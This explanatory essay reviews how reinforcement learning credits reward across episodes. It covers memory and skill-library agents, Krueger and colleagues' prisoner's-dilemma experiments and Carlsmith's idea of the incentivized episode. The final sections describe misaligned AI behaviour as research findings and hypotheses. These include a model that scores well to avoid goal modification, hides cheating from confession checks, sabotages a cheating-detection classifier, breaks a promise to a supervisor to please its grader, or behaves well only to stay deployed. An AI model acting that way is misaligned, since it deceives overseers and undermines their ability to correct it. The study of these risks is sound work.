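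Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on a harder version of ALFWorld, the simulated household. The agent could look around the room only once per episode, and the software cut every summary to 300 tokens. An agent that hadn't archived the list of locations couldn't get it back once the list left its context. Training raised the success rate from 24.2% to 85.6% and reduced the peak working context from 16,934 to 9,634 tokens. The agent also compressed its context less often, about 3 times per episode instead of 6.5, and retrieved archived text 6 to 7 times instead of once.

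The change in behaviour is strong evidence that training taught the model to use its archive. It is weaker evidence that an archive is better than a summary, because the comparison is between the same agent before and after training, in an environment altered to make retrieval necessary. A fairer test of the archive would also train an agent on the original tasks with only summaries.

### MEM1: many questions in one episode

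*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent's memory in its context instead of an external store. At every turn the model writes a new internal state that combines notes on what it has found with reasoning about what to do next, and the software then removes the older turns. The reward depends only on the answers, not on memory use. The model learns to keep useful facts because it can't answer without them.

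Existing search questions were too short to require much memory, so Zhou and colleagues joined several unrelated questions into one task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of questions and tested it on tasks of up to sixteen. The table gives the average number of correct answers per task for their model and for a model twice as large, without this training, that keeps its full history.

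| Questions per task | MEM1 (7 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.57 |

On tasks with sixteen questions, MEM1's peak token use was 27.1% of the larger model's. Training accounts for much of its lead in correct answers, because an untrained 7-billion-parameter model with the same prompt and context trimming averaged only 0.40. MEM1's average of 1.97 out of 16 is still low, and barely higher than its 1.87 out of 8. The 20-turn limit that Zhou and colleagues set for the longest tasks may explain part of this, since it allowed little more than one search per question.

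A task made of sixteen questions resembles a chain of sixteen tasks, but the model receives all the questions at the start and works through them in a single rollout. The questions are unrelated, so answering one does not help the model answer another. The model carries over its findings and a record of its progress, whereas an agent in a multi-episode trial carries over what it has learned about the task.

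### Skills that pass to the next task

Such lessons are useful when an agent faces a chain of similar tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, which trains an agent on pairs of tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that the agent controls by writing code. AppWorld groups its tasks in threes with similar instructions. While solving a task, the agent can write a function, such as one that logs in and collects a list of records, and save it as a skill if it runs without error. The skill library is empty at the start of each pair, and the second task begins with the skills saved during the first.

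With r₁ and r₂ as the ordinary rewards of the two tasks, the training rewards are

$$R_1 = r_1 + [r_1 = 1]\,[r_2 = 1]\,[\text{skill used}]$$

$$R_2 = r_2 + [r_2 = 1]\,[\text{skill used}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and "skill used" means that the agent used a skill from the first task in the second. The actions in the first task therefore earn an extra reward of 1 if both tasks succeed and the agent reuses a skill.

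This formula credits earlier writing with later success, but it does not measure how much the writing helped. Suppose the agent succeeds at the first task with probability 0.5, or 0.48 if it spends turns writing a skill, and that it always uses the skill in the second task. If the skill raises the probability of success in the second task from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected R₁ is 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.7, or about 0.82, compared with 0.5 without a skill. If the skill makes no difference, R₁ is still 0.72, and if it lowers the probability to 0.3, R₁ is 0.62. So the formula rewards the agent for writing a skill it will use, whether or not the skill helps. A plain sum of the two rewards would discourage both the useless skill and the harmful one.

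The formula also gives no reward for a skill if the first task fails. A model that gave up the first task to study the apps would lose that task's reward and receive no credit for the second, even if the studying helped. SAGE therefore encourages the model to risk a little reward on writing a skill, but not to sacrifice a whole task for information as policy B does in the LaMer comparison.

Wang, Yan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, which they first taught to imitate successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report the share of single tasks solved and the share of groups in which the agent solved all three tasks:

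| Model | Single tasks, % | Whole groups, % | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without skills | 69.2 | 51.8 | 16.4 |
| SAGE, tested without its library | 71.4 | 54.8 | 16.0 |
| SAGE, tested with its library | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 |

The library hardly changed the success rate on single tasks, but it saved about four steps and raised the share of complete groups by 5.9 points. This is consistent with a reward for using skills, since a skill can save steps on a task the agent would have solved anyway.

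The share of complete groups was 55.4% with a reward based only on task outcomes, 5.3 points lower than with the full formula. That difference can't be attributed to credit across tasks alone, because the formula also adds a bonus to the second task's own reward. An alternative called "chain-based" reached 56.6%.

### A separate model to keep the store

In SAGE, one model both solves the tasks and writes the skills, whereas *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The executor attempts each task in a group of related tasks. After each attempt, the curator reads the record and adds, changes or deletes skill files, which the executor can use in the next task. The curator also receives the system's own judgement of whether the attempt succeeded, which can be wrong. Training changes only the curator's weights.

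The curator's main reward is the average success rate on all tasks after the first, which starts with an empty skill collection. E-RL² makes a similar omission, which lets the agent do badly during practice. The omission has no such effect in SkillOS, because the curator starts work only after the first task ends and so cannot affect that task's result. *EASE* (2026) uses the same rule and also trains with different executors, so that the curator learns to suit its skills to the model that will use them.

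Dividing the work also lets the curator write without taking turns from the executor. In the example of the note, writing would then add 0 to its own session's reward and 0.20 to the total over both sessions. But no one trains the executor to gather information for later tasks. If it never opens the documentation that would help with the next task, the curator has nothing to record. SkillOS therefore optimizes only the writing of skills across a chain of tasks.

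Every token the curator writes in a group receives the same advantage, so skills it writes after the third task get credit for success on the second, and skills it writes after the last task get credit for successes they couldn't have influenced. This adds noise. Ouyang and colleagues supplement the task reward with smaller rewards for valid operations, a compact collection, and quality as judged by another model.

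On 140 ALFWorld tasks, an 8-billion-parameter executor succeeded on 47.9% without memory, 53.1% with an untrained curator of the same size, and 61.2% with the trained one. Training the curator thus added about 11 successful tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, as the curator, the executor succeeded on only 50.7%. A curator apparently has to learn from a particular executor's results what makes a skill file useful to it.

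### Comparing rollouts whose memories differ

Group comparisons assume that the rollouts in a group face the same situation, which is no longer true once each has its own store. Suppose half the rollouts begin the second session with a good note and succeed 70% of the time, while the other half have no note and succeed 50% of the time. The group mean is 0.6, so the first half's actions in that session get an average advantage of +0.1 and the second half's get −0.1, even if both halves act equally well on what they know.

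Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) focus on this problem in *Memory-R2* and describe the resulting credit as noisy or biased. With a plain group mean, the main effect should be noise, because shifting every reward in a given situation by the same amount leaves the expected update nearly unchanged. But the noise grows with the length of the chain, and their chains are long. Their system reads a series of conversations and builds a memory bank of facts, and training lengthens the series in stages from 8 to 16 to 32 sessions. At the end, a separate model with fixed weights answers questions from the bank. The reward depends on the quality of its answers, with a penalty if the bank grows too large.

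Their remedy combines a global and a local comparison. The global one runs whole series and scores the final bank. The local one picks some sessions, restores the bank as it was just before each, and reruns only that session several times. Since the reruns start from the same bank, any difference between their results comes from that session. The local reward uses questions about that session, asked immediately afterwards, so it is fairer but ignores what happens to the stored facts later.

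The global reward can also assign a loss to the wrong session. It credits a session's writing based on the questions whose answers appeared in that session. If the model deletes a fact in session 5 that it stored in session 2, the answers about session 2 get worse, and the formula assigns the loss to the writing in session 2. The question score does not penalize the deletion, and the size limit may even reward it.

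Other systems make different trade-offs between a long span and a clear signal. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), every memory-writing session receives the average result of all the question-answering sessions in its series, so a session that stored nothing useful gets the same credit as one that stored every answer. *MemBuilder* (2026) scores the memory after each session, on questions that a stronger model wrote about that session beforehand. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) gives a reason for asking more questions: a long series can contain hundreds of useful facts, and a benchmark may test only a few, which leaves most of the writing without feedback.

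That system splits the series into windows. Eight rollouts start from copies of the same memory bank and process the window, and the trainer scores each one on questions. The best resulting bank becomes the starting point for the next window. The memory lasts for the whole series, but the scores come from one window at a time. In the two-arm bandit, an agent trained this way learns to use what it knows and never to give up reward for new information. This matters less for a model that only writes to memory, because recording a fact doesn't reduce its reward. The questions stand in for later use, much as the supervisor in Carlsmith's example rewards coins that have yet to arrive. They work only if they resemble what later sessions will need.

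*Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) stores past experience unedited, so it doesn't need to credit reward to earlier memory writing. When a new task begins, a trained model adapts the stored experience to it and earns that task's reward. For example, from one stored episode the model draws advice on heating for a task with a hot potato, and advice on checking the target location for a task with a newspaper. Information carries over between tasks, but each return covers a single task.

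### Memory tools in products

Commercial agents now offer memory that lasts between conversations. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, lets Claude create, read, change and delete files in a dedicated folder on the customer's own infrastructure. The tool works with all Claude 4 and later models, and Anthropic automatically instructs Claude to keep the folder up to date, coherent and organized.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a file-based memory layer, "optimized against internal benchmarks", for agents that improve across sessions and share what they have learned. Optimizing it could have meant training the model on the results of later sessions. It could equally have meant adjusting the instructions, the file format or the way the software finds relevant files, without changing the model's weights. Anthropic doesn't disclose in these product descriptions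 whether it has ever credited a reward from one session to what the model wrote in an earlier one.

Deployment provides no such credit, because the weights stay fixed while customers use the model. If a note Claude writes on Monday saves an hour on Tuesday, Claude does not become more likely to write another. A model can still write good notes in deployment, since it may have learned to from human-written text, from following instructions, or from rollouts in which files and summaries helped it later in the same task. If a developer collected the sessions and trained on them with a return that covered both days, the setup would become a chain of tasks with a persistent store.

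*MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark of linked sessions, keeps an agent's memory between sessions and clears it at the start of each evaluation episode. This makes each evaluation episode resemble a multi-episode trial, but the benchmark doesn't update the model's weights. A high score doesn't show how a developer trained the model, because an agent can do well even if its training never credited actions in one session with reward from a later one.

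## A prisoner's dilemma between successive episodes

In the arrangements covered so far, training rewards an agent for giving up reward now for more later only if the action's return includes the later reward. A trainer who credits each action only with reward from its own episode might therefore expect no such sacrifices. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this expectation in a game small enough to check by hand. It held for a plain policy-gradient algorithm, but failed in some runs of Q-learning and often failed when they added selection among whole agents.

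The motivating example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts readers' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Changing the audience raises only later scores, so a system trained only on its present score should have no incentive to do it.

### The game

An agent chooses over and over whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and each choice counts as one episode. It plays against its own previous choice:

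$$r_t = [a_{t-1} = \text{C}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[a_t = \text{C}] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, which gives four possible rewards:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating in the current episode, but cooperating adds 1 to the next episode's reward. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per episode, and one that always defects earns −1/2. The agent cannot observe its previous choice.

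The trainer sets γ to 0, so the return of a choice is its immediate reward. If the return also included the next reward, cooperating would change it by γ − 1/2, and training would favour cooperation whenever γ was above 1/2. The summed return RL² uses, with γ at 0.99, would clearly favour cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues count defection as passing the test, because they want to know whether a learner pursues reward only within the episode it is scored on. An agent that cooperates has learned to give up reward now to increase reward in later episodes, even though training gave it no credit for those later rewards.

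### Why policy gradient defects

The simplest agent is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, adjusts this number according to the rewards. Agents trained this way almost never learned to cooperate.

The previous choice is already fixed when the agent acts, and it adds the same amount to the reward whichever action the agent takes. Like a baseline, it therefore cancels out of the expected update, leaving only the extra 1/2 for defecting. If the agent cooperates with probability c, the expected update towards defection is proportional to c(1 − c)/2, which is positive for every c between 0 and 1.

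Carlsmith discusses a similar game, in which each day's agent can take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. He reports that policy gradient should learn to defect, but he was unsure about one step of the argument, because an agent that begins in a good episode gets more reward than expected, so training might reinforce the policy that led it there.

The numbers from Krueger and colleagues' game settle this doubt for the simple case. Suppose the agent cooperates half the time, so that all four combinations in the table are equally likely and the mean reward is −0.25. After a cooperative choice, cooperating has an advantage of +0.25, so training does reinforce it, but defecting has an advantage of +0.75. After a defection, the advantages are −0.75 for cooperating and −0.25 for defecting. On average, cooperating gets −0.25 and defecting gets +0.25. A previous cooperative choice raises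 the credit for both actions equally, so it doesn't help cooperation.

### How Q-learning can sustain cooperation

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, called its Q-value. In this experiment γ was 0, so an action's Q-value was the average reward that action had earned so far. The agent took the action with the highest Q-value 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

If the previous choice were equally likely to be either action, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect. But the agent's choices come in runs, so most of its cooperative choices follow cooperation and earn 0, while each defection after the first in a run follows a defection and earns −1/2. The average for each action therefore reflects both the action itself and the choice that tends to precede it.

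This can keep an agent cooperating. Suppose it has cooperated for a while and then defects at random. The defection earns +1/2 and raises the Q-value of defecting, so the agent may start to defect regularly. Each further defection earns −1/2, which lowers the Q-value of defecting until it falls below that of cooperating. The agent then goes back to cooperating, which earns −1 the first time and 0 from then on.

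In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and both Q-values stayed close to −0.07. A cooperative choice earns −1 after a defection and 0 otherwise, so an average of −0.07 means that about 7% of cooperative choices followed a defection. By the same reasoning, about 43% of defections followed a cooperative choice. The agent must switch from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back, so cooperation must make up about 86% of all choices. This is consistent with the plotted runs, which show cooperation at around 80 to 90%.

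The agent learned to cooperate only when Krueger and colleagues gave it an invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and set the starting state as if it had just cooperated. When it did learn to cooperate, it continued to do so in runs of 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000, though they have no proof that cooperation lasts forever. Cooperation also depends on the agent not knowing its previous choice. If it knew, it could keep separate averages for episodes that follow cooperation and episodes that follow defection, and defecting is better by 1/2 in each case.

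### How selection among agents adds a longer horizon

Krueger and colleagues then combined REINFORCE with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly changes the learners' settings, in this case the learning rate. The ranking used the reward from the last of the T steps, and each learner still trained with γ at 0.

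Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Large populations with short intervals between rounds of selection often learned to cooperate. They explain that a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and that short intervals give selection more opportunities to spread its behavior.

REINFORCE compares two actions by the same agent, whereas selection compares whole agents, whose rewards include the effects of their own earlier choices. An agent that cooperates with a constant probability c earns (c − 1)/2 per episode on average. One that cooperates 80% of the time earns −0.1, and one that cooperates 20% of the time earns −0.4, so selection tends to copy the first rather than the second. Meanwhile, the policy gradient keeps pushing each agent towards defection, so the result depends on which process is stronger.

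Surprisingly, agents cooperated even with T = 1, when selection is based on a single reward. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns +1/2, so selection copies it over another agent. On the next step the copy earns +1/2, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2 and is now the worst of the five. Selection replaces it with the copy, which also defects, so defection doesn't spread to the other three. Under the same rules, both defectors would earn −1/2 on the following step, and selection would start to replace them with cooperators.

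They suggest that selection can favour cooperation either because it optimizes over a longer time, or because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is therefore in a better situation. They tested each mechanism with an algorithm that lacks the other. In one test, a second REINFORCE process replaced population-based training and maximized the summed reward of the last T steps. Agents then cooperated only when T was above 1. The other test used a Q-learning agent. It does not optimize over a longer time, but its averages can reflect the link between present and past choices.

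The same contrast appeared in a prediction problem without rewards, where a bad guess makes a later target easier to predict. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to make the bad guess, but those trained with population-based training often did.

### Rotating agents between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next episode for the learner that takes its place, which raises a rival's score. If N is larger than T, the cooperating learner can't return to that copy to benefit before the next selection.

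This reduced cooperation almost to the level without selection in both the game and the prediction problem, except in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and T = 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work in a more complex simulation of the news recommender. In this simulation, showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers use the service more or less depending on how well it suits them. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained with selection every 10 steps and 20 trained without it. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the readership change faster. The additional change appeared only at accuracies above 60%. Some change occurs in this simulation with any algorithm, so the experiment measures how much selection adds.

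Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change, and without selection it mostly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendations differ between copies.

### What could act similarly in language-model training

Language-model trainers mostly use policy gradients, which defected in this game. For training to favour sacrifices across episodes anyway, one rollout must be able to affect a later rollout's reward, and some step in development must respond to that effect. Several features of training could supply one of these conditions:

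| Feature | Documented | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among trained models | Jiang, Brbić and Moor chose a setting for RECAP by its score on separate validation problems. | Choosing by scores on linked tasks would favour models that help later tasks. |
| State left by earlier rollouts | Amazon's sandbox service has to restore a grading sandbox before reusing it. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated. | A training rollout could leave something that raises a later rollout's reward. |
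| A critic's forecasts | Hou and colleagues use forecasts in calculating an action's advantage. | A critic trained on data from several versions of a model could credit an action with the circumstances in which those versions took it, as Q-values do. |
| Training on shared projects | None of these training reports describes it. | Separately rewarded instances of a model could change one another's code. |

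State that persists between episodes does not by itself train a policy to help later ones, because the policy gradient credits a rollout only with its own reward. In the earlier example of a note on how to run the tests, training slightly discourages writing notes when each session has its own return. But a developer who compared two models over a long series of sessions in one repository would keep the one that writes notes. With the same numbers, that model succeeds in 68% of sessions and the one that doesn't write notes in 50%, and about 60 sessions per model would make this gap twice its standard error.

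Carlsmith expects outer loops of this kind to be much weaker than gradient descent in many cases, and he considers some of them weak enough to ignore, such as researchers trying out algorithms and keeping the ones that work. One reason to agree is that choosing the best of eight models gives at most three bits of information about which behaviour to keep, while gradient descent adjusts billions of weights after every batch. Still, a few choices can matter if the models already differ in the relevant habit, as the two models in the example do.

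For context swapping to work here, the developer would also have to rotate different candidate models between environments, so that one candidate's notes could help its rivals. If all the rollouts come from one model, a note that helps any other rollout still raises that model's average score.

### Carlsmith's conclusion and an objection to it

Carlsmith concludes from the cooperating agents that the unit designers call an episode may not be the span that training rewards a model for optimizing over. He thinks training can confine the incentive to a short episode even if the agent could trade reward now for reward later, and that this may be the default. But he worries that using the word "episode" for the span that training incentivizes will give readers false comfort about training in general. He recommends studying the details of each training process first and then running experiments.

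One commenter on Carlsmith's post objected that the concept of the incentivized episode is confused. Carlsmith defines it so that training does not directly pressure a model to care about anything after the episode. The commenter argued that no definition can guarantee this, because a definition determines only which events influence the updates, not which goals the updates favour. For example, developers could use tools that read a model's internal workings to reward signs that it cares about the distant future. Training would then directly encourage a long-term goal, even though all the reward arrived within the episode.

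The commenter proposed "incentivizing episode" as a better name because the episode provides the incentive. On this view, training pushes models towards a goal beyond the episode if models with that goal tend to get higher reward within it, however indirect the link. The comment had no reply as of September 2025.

Carlsmith grants in the post that a long-range goal might earn more reward, either because it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for the task, or because supervisors deliberately reward behaviour that serves a long-term aim. He writes that in those cases it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer goal. He still calls such goals "beyond-episode" because the training updates don't respond to what happens after the episode.

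This concession is hard to reconcile with a later section, where Carlsmith says that training by definition does not directly pressure a model to have such goals. The objection is right about that sentence, but it does not refute the narrower claim that a model loses no reward by ignoring what happens after the episode.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on models that pursue reward or something close to it, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the present one, rather than by calendar time. An episode can therefore include several transcripts whose combined work earns one reward. It can also be only part of a transcript. If a trainer asks a model to confess to any cheating and rewards the confession separately, the confession is its own episode. Under this definition, LaMer's trial or a chain of compacted windows is a single episode. The definition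 doesn't cover the selection of whole models, which can favour some actions because of rewards that training never credited to them.

### Goals longer than the rewarded span

Krueger and colleagues' agents consist of a single number or two averages, so there is nothing to explain beyond their behaviour. A language model could learn a goal that extends further into the future than the rewards that produced it, and Carlsmith describes two ways this might happen.

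In the first way, the model in the gold coin example might learn to want coins over all time without trying to influence its own training, since that goal does equally well in training. Later, the model might realize that it is in training and that its developers can change its goals. It could then decide that the best way to get coins in the long run is to score well now, avoid modification and pursue coins freely afterwards.

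On the second route, the model already understands its situation but has a short-range goal that lowers its reward somewhat, such as satisfying its curiosity within the episode. A longer-range version of this goal would give the model a reason to score well, so that it could keep the goal and act on it later. Gradient descent might extend the goal's range because doing so raises the reward.

The first route may well be common. Carlsmith suggests that goals may have no time limit unless something in training adds one. A model trained on mathematics problems might have the goal of getting a problem solved, and a five-minute limit on each attempt doesn't imply that the goal expires after five minutes. Models may also measure time in steps or tokens, so even a time-limited goal might extend unexpectedly far into calendar time.

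However, a longer-term goal may earn no extra reward. Whether training favours it then depends on other factors, such as which goal is simpler for the network to represent. If the longer-term goal changes the model's behaviour, it usually lowers the reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that spends its five minutes writing an impassioned letter asking the world to solve the problem within the next century. The model would get a low reward even if the letter made a solution more likely.

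Trainers can create this disadvantage on purpose by offering a model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the window, and training it not to accept. Carlsmith thinks this could often work before the model understands that it is in training. Once it does understand, a model that wants coins over all time may decline the offer because accepting would lead the trainers to change its goal. It would then answer the same way as a model that cares only about the window.

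The second route faces a different difficulty, because gradient descent moves in tiny steps and each small extension of the goal would have to raise the reward slightly. A model that cares a little further ahead might still have no reason to cooperate with training if its developers could change it again within that longer time. Carlsmith compares the route to turning a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain. He does not rule it out, because intuitions about what small changes can achieve in a system with so many parameters are unreliable.

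### Models that seek reward

A model could also learn to pursue reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

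The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding tests about style, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, an open model trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

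These results are good evidence that this run made the model more sensitive to its grader's preferences. They provide little evidence about whether it pursues reward beyond the present episode, because a model that pursues reward only in the present episode and one that pursues it across all episodes would both try to satisfy the grader. An experiment to distinguish the two would have to change the model's beliefs about whether an action that lowers reward now raises it in a later episode.

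The blog post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* examines that difference by argument. A model might care about reward beyond the episode because the names for AIs in its training text refer to models rather than to individual conversations. Its sense of self might then extend to every copy with the same weights. The post cites a model deliberately trained to cheat, which wrote a weak prompt for a classifier meant to detect cheating, although nobody would apply the classifier to that episode. The post calls this weak evidence because researchers had built the model to show such behaviour.

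Whether training removes a model's concern for other episodes depends on whether the episodes interact. A model with this concern might hide its cheating when asked to confess, so that developers don't fix the loophole, and would lose reward in the confession episode. It might help another instance with its part of a shared project and do its own part less well. It might leave clues for later episodes, which takes effort and could attract a penalty from a monitor. When episodes interact, rewarding each one separately therefore discourages such behaviour, much as the policy gradient does in the prisoner's dilemma. If episodes are fully isolated, the model can't sacrifice reward to benefit other episodes, so its concern for them can survive training.

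The post's main author tentatively puts a 55% probability on near-future reward-seeking models caring only about the present episode, 25% on their caring about later episodes and hiding this to keep their goals, and 20% on their caring about later episodes without hiding it. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they depend on several questions the post names, such as how easily training changes a model's idea of what counts as itself.

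Redwood Research adds that a model might seek something narrower or broader than an episode's reward. For example, it could care only about the return of its current action. In a rollout with one final reward and no discount, this model would behave exactly like one that seeks the episode's reward. The two can behave differently when actions have different returns, as in MAGE and RECAP.

Or the model could care about being selected for use, even at the cost of reward. This is closer to the prisoner's dilemma with selection among agents. If developers test several models and reject those that visibly chase reward, a model that behaves well in the tests because it wants to remain in use would survive, along with models that really are well behaved. Redwood Research warns that repeated selection against visible problems could favour models of this kind. The argument extends Krueger and colleagues'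 mechanism to a much more capable learner, but no experiment has yet demonstrated it in one.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the work by Højmark and colleagues, suggests that current models probably want to please their graders for its own sake and not as a means to something later, but notes that the existing results fit either reading. It proposes changing a model's beliefs about whether its graders have power over its long-term goals. If the model then paid less attention to graders it believed lacked that power, this would suggest that it had been pleasing them for the sake of a goal beyond the episode.
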